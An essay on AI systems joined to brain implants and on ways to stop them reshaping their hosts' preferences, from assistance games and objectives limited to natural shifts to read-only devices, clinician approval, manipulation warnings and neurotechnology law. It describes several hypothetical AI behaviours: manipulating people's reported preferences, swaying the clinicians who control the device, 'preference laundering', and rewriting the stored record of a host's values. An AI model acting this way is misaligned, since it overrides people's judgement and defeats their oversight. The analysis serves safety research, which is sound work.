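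This suits the smoker well, because nothing in the game forbids changing a drive that he wants changed, but it protects the lonely man much less. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated games of this kind. In each round the person sees their own current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action before responding. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The person's preferences may change between rounds, but the proof assumes that the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper also shows fundamental limits on what any method can learn when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as they can with a layer able to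 reshape its host.

Uncertainty doesn't rule out manipulation either. *Human Control* (2023) describes an assistant that must match a person's preference for 0, 1 or 2. If the assistant leaves the person alone, they report their preference accurately. If it manipulates them, it expects that their report will probably go up by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0. In this game its best policy is to manipulate the person and then subtract one from their report. If the person was immune to the manipulation, their report was accurate and subtracting one gives the wrong answer. The assistant has a reason to find out what the person wants, but no separate reason to leave their judgement intact.

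The layer's uncertainty about what its host wants may not last. If it reads his brain all day, it should grow steadily more certain, rightly or wrongly. Once it can predict his corrections, they give it no new information, so it has less reason to wait for them.

### Limiting how far the host may move

Other proposals concentrate on the result. Carroll and colleagues define a *natural-shifts* objective, which judges each step by the person as he would probably have been at that moment if the AI had done nothing:

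U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | πnoop) Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here P(θₜ = θ | πnoop) is the probability that Derek would be in cognitive state θ at step t under the policy of inaction, πnoop. Unlike initial reward, this lets the standard change as people normally do. But the layer can't help him become wiser than he would have been alone. It can also still push him into poetry, because without the AI he would have kept longing to be a poet.

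It can also lead the layer to serve drives the person doesn't have. Suppose that without a layer the lonely man would have got used to living alone, so that from day 16 a phone call would have contented him. The layer finds him friends, and he still wants them on day 16. But the layer is scored by the drives he would have had without it, so from day 16 an evening with friends nets 5 points and a phone call nets 9. Over 30 days, dropping the friends halfway earns 210 points, against 150 for keeping them, even though it will make the actual man miserable.

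Carroll and colleagues also consider a *constrained* objective. It maximises real-time reward, but allows only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This rules out good influence as well as bad. In the same example, friendship would sustain the man's need, which would otherwise fade, so the layer may not introduce him to anybody. In most of the group's examples, the only policy that meets the constraint is doing nothing.

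Carroll and colleagues' last proposal builds on unambiguous desirability, the test that a policy fails if any self the person could become rates it below inaction. Among the policies that pass, the layer picks one to which no other is better for one self without being worse for another. Where only inaction passes, as with Bob and Diana, they suggest that engineers ask whether to build the system at all.

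The test may be hardest to pass for the most powerful layers, because a layer with write access could produce more versions of a person. One version of the man, having lost all interest in people, might veto the climbing club, even though only the layer could have produced that version. Engineers could exclude such versions, but they would then be judging which changes are legitimate, and the test was supposed to avoid that judgment.

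Smaller limits may be more practical. Kanwal and Tran would cap how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline. They also point out that people often accept deliberate attempts to shape their preferences. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and health services try to change the preferences that keep people smoking. A cap tight enough to protect the lonely man's need for company would be too tight for a craving the host wants to lose. It might make sense for the cap to differ from drive to drive, with the host setting some of the limits in advance.

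### What would he have been like without it?

Nearly all these methods compare the host with somebody nobody can observe, the man he would have been without the layer. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate him:

- Engineers can simulate a trustworthy default policy and see how the person's preferences develop under it. This is the most principled method, but it needs a good model of both the person and his surroundings.
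- They can use a general rule for how such preferences usually change, such as how much people's need for company declines with age.
- They can assume that his preferences stay as they are now, which is reasonable only over a short period.

Experiments can't settle which estimate is right. Farquhar and colleagues write that, beyond a single step, experiments generally can't measure path-specific effects without further assumptions, though engineers can compute them in a simulation. A company could compare people who have layers with similar people who don't. That might show that people with layers were, as a group, losing interest in their friends, but it wouldn't show what any one of them would have wanted without one.

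It also matters when the comparison starts. If it starts on the day the man got the layer, the imaginary man soon has a different job and different friends, and after ten years his wishes may have little authority over the actual one. If the engineers restart the comparison every morning, the imaginary man stays close to the actual man, but each day's side effects become part of the next day's starting point, so a slow weakening of his need would look harmless every morning. Using both comparisons seems sensible, with a tight limit on daily change and a looser one on change since the beginning. When the two disagree, the engineers have a reason to ask the actual man about it, preferably with the layer off.

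### A layer that can only read

The engineers could avoid much of this by building the layer without stimulating electrodes. An implant that only records can't directly silence hunger or produce the warm feeling of friendship, whatever its objective. This protection doesn't depend on a theory of which changes are legitimate, and it would keep much of what people hope to gain from the technology. Arbaugh can move his cursor with recording alone, and some AI safety researchers hope that brain recordings could teach machines about human values in more detail than ratings do, for instance by separating amusement from approval.

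A layer that only reads the brain can't provide stimulation to people who would benefit from it. The woman whose implant interrupted her depression needed a device that could both read and stimulate, and the smoker might too. A layer that only reads could still coach him through a craving or remind him to see a doctor.

Words can change people too. The chatbots that flattered people after a quarrel had no access to anyone's neurons, and reading a brain could make a layer's words more effective. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours AI that learns what each individual wants, but acknowledges that a model with this knowledge could pick the arguments and emotional appeals most likely to overcome a person's resistance. Over time it might shift that person's preferences to suit its makers. The paper calls this *preference laundering*,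 because the system's aims end up looking like the user's own. A layer that talks could also affect a drive indirectly, by persuading its host to take an appetite drug.

Removing write access stops the layer from changing the host's drives through electrical stimulation, which is the faster and less visible route and one the host can't argue with. The layer can still influence those drives through language, but people have some experience of resisting that.

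### Leaving the settings to people

If a layer has write access, engineers can still prevent it from changing the controls. Today's implants mostly work this way, including the self-adjusting ones from Medtronic and Scangos's team. A layer could propose changes that take effect only after both the host and a clinician approve them, and the limits could be stored in hardware that the layer can't reprogram.

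This arrangement works well for the smoker, who can ask for the change and get it. It needs both the host and a clinician because either can fail alone. The host might end up like the woman with chronic pain, and the clinician could impose a doctor's idea of a good patient.

The arrangement is slow and expensive, and it makes the host dependent on a clinic. It also suits occasional adjustments much better than continuous ones. A device that responds to a craving within seconds can't wait for approval each time, so the clinician can approve only a range of adjustments, and the layer chooses within it. The layer could also influence the people who hold the controls, by persuading the host to ask for more and then supplying the brain recordings that convince the clinician to agree. The clinician therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the layer, such as a conversation with the host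 while the layer is off.

### An interface modelled on the anterior cingulate cortex

The remaining proposals would leave the layer able to influence its host but make the influence easier to notice. Tomer Barak, who advises brain scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on AI, takes his model from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region between the limbic system and the prefrontal cortex. In Barak (2026), *Do We Still Need Scientists?*, he describes it as detecting conflicts between emotional and reasoned evaluations and holding them open until the person has dealt with them. A chat window, he argues, only transmits messages. A better interface would do four further things:

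- It would keep a lasting record of the person's values, intuitions and earlier positions, compare the AI's output with it, and point out where they diverge.
- It would keep its own account of where the AI is unreliable, because an AI can sound equally confident whether it is right or wrong.
- It would slow down decisions with high stakes.
- It would remember when the person overruled the AI and turned out to be right, and give their judgement more weight in similar cases.

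Barak was writing about scientists who work with AI, and he says none of this exists as a fully realised technology. He also repeats the old story that the neocortex grew over an earlier limbic brain, but the design doesn't depend on it.

The record might contain the lonely man's statement that he never wants to stop needing friends. If the layer then began recommending evenings alone, the interface would show him the conflict. He could reply that he had changed his mind, so the interface wouldn't block a change he wanted. The smoker would see at most a note that his request fitted what he had said for years. This is an advantage over the objectives that permit only inaction.

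Its weakness is that the record and the warnings need protecting as well. If the layer updates the record, it can gradually make the man's "earlier" values match his present ones. The interface is also supposed to learn which conflicts matter, and if it learned this from the host's reactions to its warnings, it might stop giving the unwelcome ones, for the same reason that chatbots learn to flatter. Barak notes that the cingulate cortex reshapes activity on both sides of a conflict, and an interface that did the same could also change the host.

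A proposal for *structural accountability*, which builds on Barak's, would use signals of what people value to shape an AI's reasoning from the start, instead of only to filter its answers at the end. The argument draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of people with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex that combines emotional signals with planning. These patients could still reason about their options but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. An AI whose values came from late training might be similarly brittle.

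A layer would plausibly make better plans if the host's feelings influenced them throughout. But that influence wouldn't stop the layer from altering the feelings, and a layer with write access could still make its planning easier by quieting a signal. The proposal is also meant to preserve the authority of the limbic system, which a host doesn't always want. The smoker's craving, for example, is a limbic signal that he has asked for help against.

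### Warning the host

An implant might also help its host notice manipulation as it happens. It could give him something like an expert meditator's awareness of his own mind, and alert him when a conversation stirred up fear or guilt that he wouldn't endorse on reflection. One objection is that the implant's recordings would also give a manipulative AI a better picture of him.

There is now good evidence that warnings can work in text. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording and explained what aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved towards the chatbot's aim 78 per cent less than those of people who got no warnings. They also judged the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical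 and reliable.

The design of the warnings seems to matter. In interviews, 12 people who had tried an early version said they paid the most attention to a short label under a message. One said the labels explained a feeling of being pushed that they hadn't been able to identify. Few used a permanent side panel listing every tactic so far, and some found it overwhelming. A host who wore a layer all day would presumably tire of warnings sooner than someone in a short experiment.

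Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the result doesn't show whether the warnings would also have put people off good advice. Smith and colleagues recognise this danger. The smoker, for example, might reject honest encouragement to quit if a warning labelled it emotional pressure. The researchers also chose the chatbot's hidden aim themselves, whereas a layer's harmful habit might come from training that nobody fully understood, in which case there would be no hidden aim for a warning to reveal.

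A pulse of current has no wording to highlight, either. The nearest equivalent would be a tamper-proof log of every stimulation, kept by a separate device from a different company and open to the host and his doctor. The log would show which pulses the layer had delivered, but perhaps not what they had changed in him.

### What current rules cover

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It says governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it strongly emphasizes informed consent. It advises against non-medical use by children and adolescents, and calls for closer regulation of products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The Recommendation doesn't bind governments, so its effect depends on the laws they pass.

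The European Union's AI Act does bind companies. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make informed decisions and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An explanatory passage notes that brain-machine interfaces could make such manipulation easier. The ban isn't meant to affect lawful medical treatment given with consent, so a clinic could probably still treat the smoker.

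Both sets of rules are better suited to dealing with a layer that forces a change on an unwilling person than with one that first makes him willing. The UNESCO text relies heavily on consent, and a layer can spend a month bringing a person to give it. The European ban requires significant harm, which may be hard to show if a man who no longer wants friends sincerely tells the regulator that he has never been happier.
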